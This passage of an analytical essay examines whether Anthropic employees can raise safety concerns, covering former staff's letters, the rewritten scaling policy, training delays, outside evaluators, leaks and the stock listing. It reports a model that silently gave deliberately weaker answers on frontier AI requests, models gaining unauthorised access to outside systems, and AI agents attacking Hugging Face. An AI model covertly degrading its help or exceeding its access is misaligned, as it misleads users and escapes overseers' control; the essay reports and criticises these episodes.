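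His best evidence is his own experience. He was proud of his work and found it deeply unsettling to think it might have made the world worse. He writes that he didn't fully appreciate how motivated his own reasoning was until he left. While still at Anthropic he had called its culture a "hive mind", according to the Chinese news site ifeng's summary of a Business Insider article about the letter. Even then he hadn't realised that the company's distrust might be turning important potential partners into enemies.

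Rules against retaliation and anonymous reporting channels help employees who know something is wrong but are afraid to say so, not employees who have sincerely persuaded themselves that nothing is wrong. If Zarkesh is right, some Anthropic employees lose their concerns before they have the chance to raise them, and would truthfully tell a reporter that they feel free to speak.

The same suspicion applies to him. Someone who has given up a good job has a motive to believe that leaving was right, and ifeng reported that his conversations since leaving had made him surer of it. Some of those conversations were with people at other AI companies, who have an obvious interest in persuading him that they aren't so bad, so he may have exchanged one set of biases for another. Zarkesh and Coxon, who left within a few weeks of each other, both thought Anthropic was too suspicious of its competitors.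 Their agreement makes the observation more credible, but Zarkesh published his letter long after Coxon's posts had spread worldwide, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

Several of his larger claims may be true, but as an infrastructure lead he was no better placed to judge them than a well-read outsider. He thinks Anthropic has sped up the AI race by advancing the frontier and by pushing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He also believes it has helped China through distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another.

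The letter also describes a disagreement that could soon test his theory. OpenAI had published its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text and are normally among a lab's most closely guarded figures. Zarkesh calls this "a true olive branch" and thinks it could help the companies agree on a shared way to slow down. He accepts that the measure is only a rough guide to how much harm a model can do, and that OpenAI may prefer it out of self-interest. But he worries that Anthropic will find reasonable objections to any mechanism that would make it lose its position, and won't be able to tell whether those objections are about safety or about winning.

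According to ifeng, Zarkesh complained that Amodei had given the disclosure a single sentence in an essay, which he found very dismissive. He would like Amodei and Sam Altman to talk to each other more. One sentence is a thin response to something a former team leader considers so important, although a public essay wouldn't normally include the details of such a negotiation.

Zarkesh urged his former colleagues still at Anthropic to get out of the company and meet other people in the industry. This was a more modest request than the one Fortune attributed to employees who broke ranks in September, who asked former colleagues to consider whether they wanted to keep working on the technology. Zarkesh still describes Amodei as driven by an immense care for the world.

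### Open debate and private chats

The four named critics wrote mostly about strategy and their own doubts. Former employees who spoke to the magazine Wired addressed openness more directly. Some described a lively internal debate in which leaders answer their critics, while others said that people kept their sharpest criticism to private chats.

Both groups' accounts could be accurate. Someone who enjoys arguing on Slack sees plenty of argument there, but can't know what colleagues say in chats that don't include them. The former employees who knew about the private criticism had seen something the others might have missed, so their account should probably count for more on this point.

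Criticism in a private chat doesn't prove that people are afraid. Staff everywhere complain to friends about their bosses, often about things they wouldn't bother to raise formally. Anthropic also restricts some research, so people have to discuss it in private channels. It would help to know what the criticism was about. Jokes about the chief executive can stay private without endangering anybody, but the company has a serious problem if an evaluator tells three friends that a test result is wrong and tells nobody who can fix it, even if no manager has discouraged her from speaking.

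That would be silence rather than suppression, and a company could easily miss it. When a concern is suppressed, someone has at least seen it and might later admit that.

### The accounts and the four steps

The former employees provide useful evidence about the first three of the four steps that a concern has to pass. They are less able to judge the fourth, whether a decision could have changed, because someone who loses an argument about strategy sees the outcome but rarely learns what would have altered it. Vendrov's plan was mostly settled before he arrived, and Coxon didn't want the company to make the decision at all.

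In the table, "not known" means that the former employee's public statements described above don't settle the matter.

| Account | Noticed a problem | Raised it without penalty | Got a reasoned answer | Decision could change | Kind of complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendrov, 2022–23 | Yes, partly as a gut feeling | Partly; he swallowed some doubts | Yes, and he lost the arguments | Doubtful; leaders had mostly settled the strategy | Strategy, with some self-imposed silence |
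| Sharma, 2023–26 | Yes | He wrote two internal documents; any penalty is not known | Not known | Not known for the pressures he described | Unclear, because he gave no incident |
| Coxon, 2026 | Yes, mainly a future danger | Not known before he resigned | Not known | Not known; he rejected the company's right to decide | Strategy |
| Zarkesh, 2024–26 | Only partly until he left | Not known | Not known | Yes, but with a very high bar if Anthropic might fall behind | Strategy and motivated reasoning |
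| Wired's former staff who described lively debate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not known | None about openness |
| Wired's former staff who described private criticism | Yes | Only in private | Unlikely, if leaders never saw it | Unlikely, for the same reason | Silence |

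## Have concerns raised by staff changed the company's decisions?

Former employees could rarely say what would have changed a decision they disagreed with, so this section starts with the decisions themselves. Outsiders can trace at least part of the history of several. Anthropic kept an expensive filter, dropped a promise, delayed a training run, let outside evaluators into its offices and reportedly withdrew a hidden restriction on one of its models. It also uses its employees' opinions as formal evidence about risk.

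### The bioweapons filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began protecting its most capable models with stricter classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. According to one source in The Information's August 2026 profile of Amodei, the finance team objected to the cost of the classifiers on the Claude 4 models, and Amodei kept them anyway. A single source is weak evidence, but the story is believable. In a Chinese translation of the profile, 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), an investor recalls noting an unusual risk before investing in Anthropic: he didn't believe Amodei really cared about making money.

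This is an odd example of staff influence, because the staff who objected lost. They were worried about money, and Amodei, the chief executive, chose safety. That reflects well on his priorities, but it doesn't show what happens when a safety researcher objects to something he wants to do. Somebody presumably argued for the filters too, perhaps Mrinank Sharma, who put defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism into production. We don't know what that person said or whether it swayed Amodei.

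Amodei also had less freedom than the story suggests, and the RSP may have protected the filters more than anybody's arguments did. Under the version in force at the time, Anthropic had publicly promised not to deploy models without adequate safeguards, so removing the filters to save money could well have broken that promise. When Anthropic (2026) announced the rewritten RSP, it credited the old one with leading the company to develop better classifiers in order to comply.

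In that announcement, Anthropic said it had put this level of safeguards in place "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". But in his October reply to Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei listed the biological safeguards among steps that were "very costly to us commercially". Both descriptions could be true of a company this rich, but the first helped Anthropic argue that it might not be able to put stricter safeguards in place, and the second helped Amodei defend the company's record.

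Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that Anthropic had left its bioweapon filters off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors, about 400,000 a day. Anthropic disclosed this itself in a Risk Report and downgraded its February verdict. Either nobody noticed for most of a year, or somebody noticed and couldn't get it fixed, which would be a much worse sign of how Anthropic handles staff concerns.

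### The promise Anthropic dropped

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the RSP and dropped its best-known promise. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, which summarises a Time magazine article, describes it as a pledge never to train an AI system unless the company could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the old commitment as "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". This is a little weaker, because it requires the company to put safeguards in place but not to guarantee that they will work.

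In the new version, Anthropic promises to delay only under conditions that depend on its competitors, mainly when it has a clear lead. The promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so it lapses if a careless rival catches up.

Jared Kaplan, a founder and the chief science officer, told Time that leaders didn't feel it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Kaplan was the RSO as recently as December, so proposing such changes had been part of his job. Amodei and the board approved the revision unanimously.

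Anthropic gave three reasons for it:

- Its tests could no longer settle the question. The models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company couldn't argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the end.
- Governments had acted slowly, and politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
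- One company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited RAND, a research organisation, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

The first reason is the most persuasive, because a promise that depends on crossing a line is hard to keep if nobody can tell where the line is. The third is weaker than it looks. Anthropic had left the higher safety levels largely undefined, so it was abandoning requirements it had mostly not written yet. It deserves some credit for refusing to write easy ones, on the grounds that this would undermine the policy's intent. But the company also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it pauses while less careful developers carry on, "has not yet arisen".

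Anthropic's announcement doesn't include employees' views of the revision. The known critics, including Zarkesh and Calvin, spoke up months later, and Amodei replied to Calvin that the company needed the flexibility. Staff may have debated the revision at length beforehand. Many probably supported it, since they already accepted the argument about careless rivals. Without a record of any debate, the revision doesn't show whether leaders heeded staff or ignored them.

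The staff lost a rule that a researcher with an unfinished safeguard could point to without having to win an argument about how large the risk was. Anthropic calls the old policy an internal "forcing function", meaning that it compelled the company to treat important safeguards as requirements for a launch. Anthropic hopes that the public goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap will keep up some of this pressure, and they may. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished one goal, an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. But a team that misses a Roadmap goal doesn't have to stop anything.

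Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. In April it changed how it uses internal feedback on Risk Reports, and added that it might consider pausing even where its commitments about competitors don't require it. In July it adjusted the threshold for automated research because of issues that had "come up in discussion". It did not say who took part in the discussion, so employees may have got some of what they wanted without outsiders knowing.

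### Three delays

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next frontier model until January. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) reported that the delay was six weeks or more and didn't stop all of the company's research and development. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also described a delay to training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described a delay to the model's release, and seems to have combined three separate decisions. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse weren't good enough, and had limited its staff's use of one model while it strengthened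 monitoring.

The training delay is well sourced. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it had delayed pretraining a new base model for more than a month to guard against theft of the weights, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reported. This is probably the same delay, although there could have been two. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay because a company can face legal penalties for misleading investors.

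It is harder to establish what Anthropic loses by delaying the run. The company warned investors that safety measures might slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth. The computers reserved for the run can presumably do other work in the meantime, so the main loss is probably some of the company's lead.

Amodei said no particular incident prompted the delay in training Anthropic's next model. AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), a summary of other outlets' reporting, says the delay was meant to resolve newly recognised security concerns, replace some of what outside parties supply, and improve alignment and security. More than 100 technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards work.

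Somebody identified those security concerns, quite likely a member of the security team. If so, staff prompted the delay simply by doing their jobs and reporting what they found. The paused releases are an even better example. Anthropic tested its classifiers, found them inadequate and pushed back some launches. If employees ran those tests, their results delayed launches, which is strong evidence that a concern can change a decision. But Amodei didn't say who raised the problem or whether anyone resisted, so we can't tell whether an employee had to persuade reluctant leaders or the leaders had ordered the review themselves.

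The six-week delay to pretraining does not show that the company also acted on Jacob Coxon's concerns. Coxon worked on pretraining and resigned in September, before the delay, over the pace of the race. The delay was for security and does not end the race. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he now wants it to go more slowly.

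### Evaluators in the building

Coxon more plausibly influenced Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators. He resigned on 8 September 2026. On 12 September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that Amodei had promised this access in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *I Agree With Jacob*, a post by the software blogger paddo (2026), Amodei had also said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that chief executives' calls for a slowdown added to the public attention that followed Coxon's posts. From the dates alone, the resignation seems to have forced the company to make this decision.

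Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, announced that one of the evaluators would be Accenture, a large consulting firm. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Companies rarely agree on sums like that in ten days, so the talks had probably begun before Coxon resigned. He may still have affected the timing or tone of Amodei's essay.

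Amodei gave other reasons. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights two developments that Amodei said had changed his mind: AI systems were now helping to build their successors, including at Anthropic, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Ball also quotes Amodei's concession that in the company's own safety documents "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An employee who found her test missing from a Risk Report might raise the same concern, but Amodei doesn't seem to have been quoting an employee.

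Outside evaluators had also argued that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late, because a model can do serious harm while only the company is using it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) appeared after Amodei's promise, but it cites older arguments for this view, including one that METR published in January 2025.

The July staff letter asked the US government for help in pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei, Kaplan and another founder, Jack Clark, also signed it, which makes it weaker evidence that staff put pressure on the company's leaders. Employees may have persuaded Amodei, the chief executive, to sign, or he may have made it safe for them to sign. Fortune also described Anthropic and OpenAI as apparently competing to look more attentive to safety without losing customers, which could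 explain much of what both companies did that autumn.

Amodei's second essay suggests another way staff could have influence. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. If that works on rivals, it should work on Anthropic too. A researcher who can easily find another job has some power over her employer without filing a complaint, and a very public resignation like Coxon's threatens future hiring as well as the company's reputation.

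Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team now had access like an employee's and would publish its risk assessments. Whoever prompted the decision, it may help employees with later concerns, because they can speak directly to evaluators who don't report to Amodei. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) counted only six people on the team, roughly one for every 900 employees.

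### The hidden restriction

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures about a model. One paragraph disclosed that Fable would give weaker help, without telling the user, when it detected certain requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models. In *Anthropic accused of 'secret sabotage' as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities*, Goldman (2026) contrasted this with Fable's limits on biology and cybersecurity, where users see a notice and get an answer from a less powerful model. Without a notice, users could receive a deliberately poor answer and think their own question was at fault.

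Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It argued that enforcing its restriction this way avoided speeding up the work of the people most willing to violate its terms. That is a real safety argument, but the secrecy turned even some usual allies against the company.

Researchers objected on social media within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the measure "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its own best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's research. A former White House adviser thought the episode strengthened the argument that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly.

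Anthropic reportedly withdrew the measure within days. The evidence for the withdrawal is weaker than for the restriction, which the company described in its own system card. If the reports are right, this was the fastest reversal of all, and outsiders brought it about. Unlike most employees, they had a large audience, no manager at Anthropic and, in some cases, a subscription they could cancel. The change was also easy to make, since Anthropic could drop the secrecy without delaying a model.

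One of the critics, Behnam Neyshabur, had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist. He wrote that he had argued "for the last eight months" that things were heading this way. Goldman doesn't report whether Neyshabur made any of those arguments while he still worked at Anthropic. If he did, the company heard the objection from a senior employee months before the public raised it.

Andrej Karpathy, who had announced a month earlier that he was joining Anthropic, praised Fable on X but wrote that its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch". This is a mild example of a current employee publicly criticising a product, and he was asking for less caution.

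### Staff opinion as evidence

Anthropic has also used its employees' judgement more formally, by surveying them for system cards and Risk Reports about what a model can do. Their answers matter more now that its other tests are often inconclusive. Its research scientists and engineers are sensible people to ask, because one version of the threshold for automated research is that models could replace all of them at a competitive cost.

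The two faults that METR found in the February 2026 survey, its sample size and its framing, can both be serious. If none of 20 researchers says a model could do a junior colleague's job, quite a large minority of all researchers may still think it could. Even if 14% thought so, a random sample of 20 would include none of them about one time in twenty. The sample may also not be random, since people who volunteer for a survey about Claude may use it more than their colleagues do.

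The policy's own arithmetic illustrates the framing problem. Part of the other version of the threshold is that AI progress runs at double its normal rate. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing and three times better algorithms, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. Suppose AI makes researchers twice as productive, all of the extra productivity goes into better algorithms, and computing grows as before.

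| Year | Computing | Algorithms | Combined gain | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3× | 3× | 9× | 1 |
| Researchers twice as productive | 3× | 9× | 27× | 1.5 |
| Threshold | 3× | 27× | 81× | 2 |

If an employee truthfully reported that Claude had doubled her output, that would put the company about halfway to the threshold. Even that estimate is generous, because doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress, as Anthropic notes. Survey answers about how much faster employees work therefore don't measure whether the company has reached the threshold.

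Answering yes also has consequences, because crossing this threshold can trigger an outside review and some of Anthropic's promises to delay. Staff who know this may bias their answers in either direction. More importantly, a survey about the model's ability doesn't measure dissent. An engineer could answer that the model can't replace her, which would count as reassuring evidence, and still think that nobody should release it.

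### Did the concern cause the decision?

| Decision | Who raised a concern, and where | Result and cost | Quality of the evidence | Did staff concern cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bioweapons filters | Finance team; channel not known | Filters stayed; Anthropic calls the cost both reasonable and high | One unnamed source | No; the objectors lost |
| Drop the RSP promise | Leaders; staff views not known | Staff lost a firm rule to cite | Good for the wording and reasons, nothing on internal debate | Not known |
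| Delay pretraining | Probably security staff, through their work | At least six weeks | Good: prospectus and Amodei's essay | Plausible |
| Admit evaluators | Outside evaluators; Coxon raised a broader concern on X | At least $1 billion for the work with Accenture | Good for the decision, weak for its cause | Perhaps the timing |
| Withdraw the hidden restriction | Outside researchers and a former employee, on social media | Reportedly gone within days, at little cost | Good for the restriction, weaker for the withdrawal | Probably not |
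| Use staff surveys in risk assessments | Employees, when the company asks | Answers count as evidence; effect on releases not known | Anthropic chooses the questions | Partly, but only on what models can do |

Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so almost any decision will match what some of them wanted. How much a match proves depends on what the company would have done anyway. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that Anthropic's leaders take staff concerns seriously, and thinks leaders who do would have had a 90% chance of delaying the training run. Leaders who ignored their staff still had plenty of reasons to delay in autumn 2026, including the Hugging Face attack and a public backlash against AI, so suppose their chance was 60%. The delay should then raise the reader's confidence only from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). In a quiet year, when leaders who ignored their staff would have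 had only a 10% chance of delaying, the same delay would raise it to 90%.

Mowshowitz makes a similar point about Amodei's list of costly safety decisions, which includes the biological safeguards and a delay to Mythos, an earlier model. He thinks other legitimate considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, including in ways the public couldn't see, though he doesn't suspect a nefarious scheme behind any of them. The list also contains only decisions that Amodei is proud of, so it would omit a junior engineer's attempt to persuade her team to fix a dangerous bug, whether or not she succeeded.

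One dated objection would be better evidence than another list. Anthropic could publish an employee's memo about the classifiers, along with the launch date planned the day before she sent it and the date the company chose afterwards. If Anthropic considers the memo too sensitive to publish, METR could read it and report whether it changed the launch date.

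## Have leaks, rapid hiring and the stock market listing made open discussion harder?

At least two of Amodei's frank Slack messages to staff have leaked to reporters. The first, in July 2025, embarrassed him. The second, in March 2026, angered the White House and led to a public apology. Anthropic has since roughly doubled its staff and sold shares to the public, so another leak would probably do it more harm.

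### The message about Gulf money

In July 2025, Amodei told employees that Anthropic planned to seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. WIRED's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Will Pursue Gulf State Investments After All* reports that he conceded the money would probably enrich "dictators" and called this "a real downside". But he thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

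The plan reversed Anthropic's 2024 decision to refuse Saudi money. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic to Seek Gulf State Investments Despite Ethical Concerns*, he estimated that the Middle East had more than $100 billion to offer and argued that Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier of AI without it. The company would try to sell only narrow, purely financial stakes, so that the investors gained no control over the technology.

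The leak let outsiders check the message against what Amodei had said in public. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* compared it with his earlier argument that "Democracies need to be able to set the terms" on which powerful AI arrives. He looked inconsistent, and that embarrassment seems to have been the main harm.

The message also supports his claim to be candid with staff. He used the word "dictators", which a press office would probably have cut, and he gave employees the best argument against his own plan. However, he appears to have been explaining a plan that the leaders had already settled on, so an employee who objected would have been asking them to reverse it.

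Amodei didn't become more guarded after this leak, because the next message to reach the press was much blunter.

### The memo about OpenAI and Trump

Amodei wrote it on Friday 27 February 2026, within hours of several announcements. President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company wouldn't allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary had moved to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a national security designation that could drive away military contractors. OpenAI had quickly made its own deal with the Pentagon.

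Amodei told staff that OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", according to The Information's *Anthropic CEO Memo* (2026). Newcomer's *Anthropic’s Poorly Timed Truth Telling* quotes him as saying the administration disliked Anthropic because the company hadn't donated to Trump, had supported AI regulation and, unlike Sam Altman, hadn't given Trump "dictator-style praise". He also called OpenAI's employees "gullible" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*). That was unkind as well as careless, since many of those employees had signed open letters supporting Anthropic's position.

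The Information published the memo on 4 March. The next day, Amodei apologised for its tone and said it didn't reflect his "careful or considered views". He repeated the apology in an interview with The Economist, which TBPN Digest's *Dario Amodei publicly apologizes for leaked internal memo* (2026) summarised. The New York Sun's *Anthropic CEO Apologizes to Administration Over Leaked Memo* reported that he thought it had been wrong to write a "casual" memo on the subject. In Newcomer's view, Amodei had told the truth at a terrible moment.

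How much harm the leak did is harder to establish. People involved in the discussions told Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Amodei grows up on the job*, that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute. Others told him that the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. Peers took a similar view in *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise* on the day the memo came out. By 6 March Amodei had confirmed that the designation was official.

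The threat came before the leak, so the leak can't have caused it. At most, the leak ruined a settlement that might have failed anyway, and the evidence for that comes from unnamed people. But the designation has been a lasting problem. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has warned investors of "significant reputational harm" regardless of how the case ends.

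The government also treated the company's culture as a reason for distrust. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said he didn't want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model whose bias came from "their constitution, their culture, their people". He was talking about Claude, but a leaked memo full of political opinions made his case easier to believe, so a cautious executive would decide to keep such opinions off Slack.

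An executive worried about another leak would probably cut both Amodei's comments about whom he considers gullible and his claim that OpenAI's safeguards were for show. The comments about gullibility have little to do with safety, but Anthropic's researchers could check the claim about OpenAI and tell him if he was wrong.

Albergotti thought the memo was bound to leak and hoped Amodei would become "a more mature and calculating CEO" without the company losing its soul. That might please investors, but employees reading a calculating memo would mostly learn what their chief executive wouldn't mind having published.

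Neither Amodei nor the company seems to have announced any change in how he writes to staff. In April, a month after the apology, Amol Avasare described open arguments with him, and in November the Washington Post still described long memos on Slack. So the habit has continued, though his tone may have changed. Before this memo leaked, Amodei had told Dwarkesh Patel that leaders could be "entirely unfiltered" with staff they trusted.

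### Why size makes leaks more likely

A message can leak more easily from a large company than from a small one, even if their employees are equally loyal. Suppose each reader independently has a 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) chance of leaking a given message. The chance that at least one of *n* readers leaks it is then 1 − 0.9998ⁿ. The last column applies this to 26 messages, one for each all-hands meeting in a year.

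| Readers | Chance that one message leaks | Chance of at least one leak in 26 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 19% |
| 250 | 5% | 73% |
| 2,500 | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 5,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

A chief executive with forty employees, about the number Anthropic had in late 2022, could write freely to them every two weeks and probably go a year without a leak, but one with 5,000 should expect most of what he writes to appear in the press.

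The one-in-5,000 probability is invented and probably too high. With 2,500 readers, it implies that about ten of 26 messages leak each year, far more than reporters have published. If only one of the 26 leaked, the chance per reader would be about one in 64,000. At that rate, Anthropic's current 5,300 employees would leak about two messages a year, which is still enough to make a writer careful.

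Readers don't act independently either, because they are all more likely to leak a shocking message than a dull one. The messages that leak are therefore mostly those in which a leader is being most candid or is losing his temper.

A writer who accepted the one-in-5,000 figure and wanted to keep the risk to about 5% could write to about 250 people. Anthropic's minimum of 200 readers for the full Risk Report is within that limit, but the danger of publishing details about risky capabilities is enough on its own to justify a short list.

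Employees face the same calculation. A researcher who posts in an open channel that a model isn't ready risks seeing her words, and perhaps her name, in an article about chaos at Anthropic. She may also not want to give competitors an argument to use against the company. Her risk is tiny in a private chat with nine friends. That could explain some of the private criticism that former staff described to Wired, although people also use private chats to avoid annoying their managers.

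### Who is joining, and why

In November 2024, Amodei said Anthropic had grown from about 300 people to 950 in less than a year and had then slowed hiring on purpose, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies. "Talent density beats talent mass," he said. The slowdown didn't last, and even if nobody has left since, at most 18% of the staff in September 2026 were there when he said it.

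The newcomers also do different jobs. When the company had about 2,300 people, Fortune reported that it was hiring many salespeople, customer support engineers and marketing staff. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported more than 500 open positions in August. About 90 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 47 in security.

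A salesperson, however honest, is less likely than a researcher to notice that a safety test went wrong, and she may have promised a customer the model that failed it. As other jobs make up more of the staff, safety researchers become a smaller share of the audience for any argument on Slack. These are reasonable expectations based on the hiring figures, which don't measure how anyone behaves.

Amodei reportedly worries that newer employees are joining for the wrong reasons. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* attributed this claim to one unnamed source in August 2026, and other outlets repeated it without adding evidence. *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats* (Landymore, 2026) drew on Axios' reporting, but its headline is much harsher than anything the source attributed to Amodei.

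If the source is right, Amodei might respond by telling staff less. But people who came for the money aren't obviously the most likely to leak, since a large stake in the company is a strong reason to keep damaging messages private. An employee who believes in the mission and thinks the company has betrayed it has a better motive for sending one to a reporter.

Newcomers who care less about the mission might even help internal debate. Someone from an ordinary software company may ask why a release has to happen this month, while colleagues who have spent years worrying about rivals take the answer for granted. She would need to know enough to ask a good question and be confident enough to persist.

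Anthropic tries to check motives in its culture interview. One applicant told Axios they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue, and a former employee said interviewers get suggested questions, not a script. Two former employees said this question was not in the interview before, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, suggest candidates were getting it in 2025.

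One person on Blind said they had told their interviewer that they wouldn't be happy if the stock went to zero, and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business. "The interviewer didn't seem to like that answer," they wrote. The answer was reasonable and probably sincere. Some candidates pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching, and a coach would presumably advise them to sound more positive about the stock becoming worthless. A company that wants employees to disagree with their bosses should be careful about penalizing honest answers in interviews.

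Five people, three of them former employees, told Nolan in November that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its safety culture. Because they agree, their accounts are better evidence that growth has strained that culture than one source's account of the chief executive's private worries. Still, five is a small number, and former employees may remember the early company too fondly.

Their claim concerns what people at Anthropic care about, which can change without anyone becoming afraid to speak. A team could lose interest in safety and still argue freely about everything else. Conversely, a very worried team might say little because everyone assumes the leaders already know.

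An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company had sought "a race to the top on safety" and remained true to its vision of putting safety and humans at the centre. Daniela Amodei described a "safety-first" culture on the day of the listing. Both statements describe what the company is trying to do, so Nolan's five sources could accept them and still think it has sometimes struggled.

### What changes when the shares are public

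Some consequences of the listing are already documented, but claims about how it affects what employees say are mostly predictions, because Anthropic had been public for only about two weeks by early December 2026.

| Change | Already documented | Only expected |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Anthropic has told investors about catastrophic risks and its dispute with the Pentagon | Lawyers restrict what staff may post, or press them to match the official wording |
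| Share price | The company's value fell sharply after the first day | Leaders write less frankly because a leak could move the price |
| Staff wealth | Many employees own valuable shares | Some keep quiet until their shares vest; others can afford to leave and speak |
| Pressure from shareholders | Anthropic has told investors that AI capabilities may outrun safety measures | Staff find it harder to win a delay |

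US law forbids employees of a listed company to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. If a researcher posts in her notebook channel that the next model has failed a major test, everybody who reads it may have to stop trading the company's shares until the news is public, so a company lawyer would much rather she told only a few people. *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, an article from June, noted that companies preparing to list have to tighten internal policies. Those could include rules for Slack, but the article was describing listings in general.

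The law also complicates public warnings from staff. Before the prospectus came out, The State of AI, a site that comments on the industry, pointed out that if Anthropic played down the danger, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, would be on record contradicting it. An investor who lost money could cite his posts as evidence that the company had known better. The site also noted that securities law is written as if the worst outcome were financial, which doesn't fit a warning about extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* includes a mock warning in which managers consider the collapse of civilisation acceptable for the sake of their noble mission.

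Anthropic chose to disclose a great deal in its IPO filing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk section runs to about 69,800 words, more than four times the length of Meta's when it went public. Nolan found that Anthropic acknowledges concern about existential risk even "within our organization". That may protect dissenters a little, because an employee who says publicly that AI could kill everyone is now repeating something her employer has told its shareholders.

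An employee who says more about the risks than the prospectus does has less protection. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, to make Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan for aligning superintelligence, for example, is much stronger than a warning that things could go wrong.

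Anthropic's account of its security tests in the prospectus is a more specific example. According to Mills, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and said it had found no evidence that they pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. An employee who thinks this account is too reassuring now disagrees with a legal document as well as with her manager. She may also know that colleagues spent weeks agreeing on the wording with lawyers, which would make her objection more awkward for her to raise and for others to accept.

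The prospectus also contains warnings about the company's priorities. Anthropic told investors that its success depends heavily on having the best models, and that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) calls the company's governance "novel" and directs investors to risk factors about it. Anthropic therefore presents the arrangements meant to protect its mission as a financial risk to shareholders.

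Anthropic also admitted that its people may lose sight of what is happening inside the company. Its models write a large share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. Mills reported Anthropic's warning that this work could move faster than human reviewers can follow. Employees speaking up doesn't help much if a flawed test passes from one Claude model to another without a person seeing it. Such gaps in human review may matter more than the listing's effect on people's willingness to talk.

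### Share prices and personal fortunes

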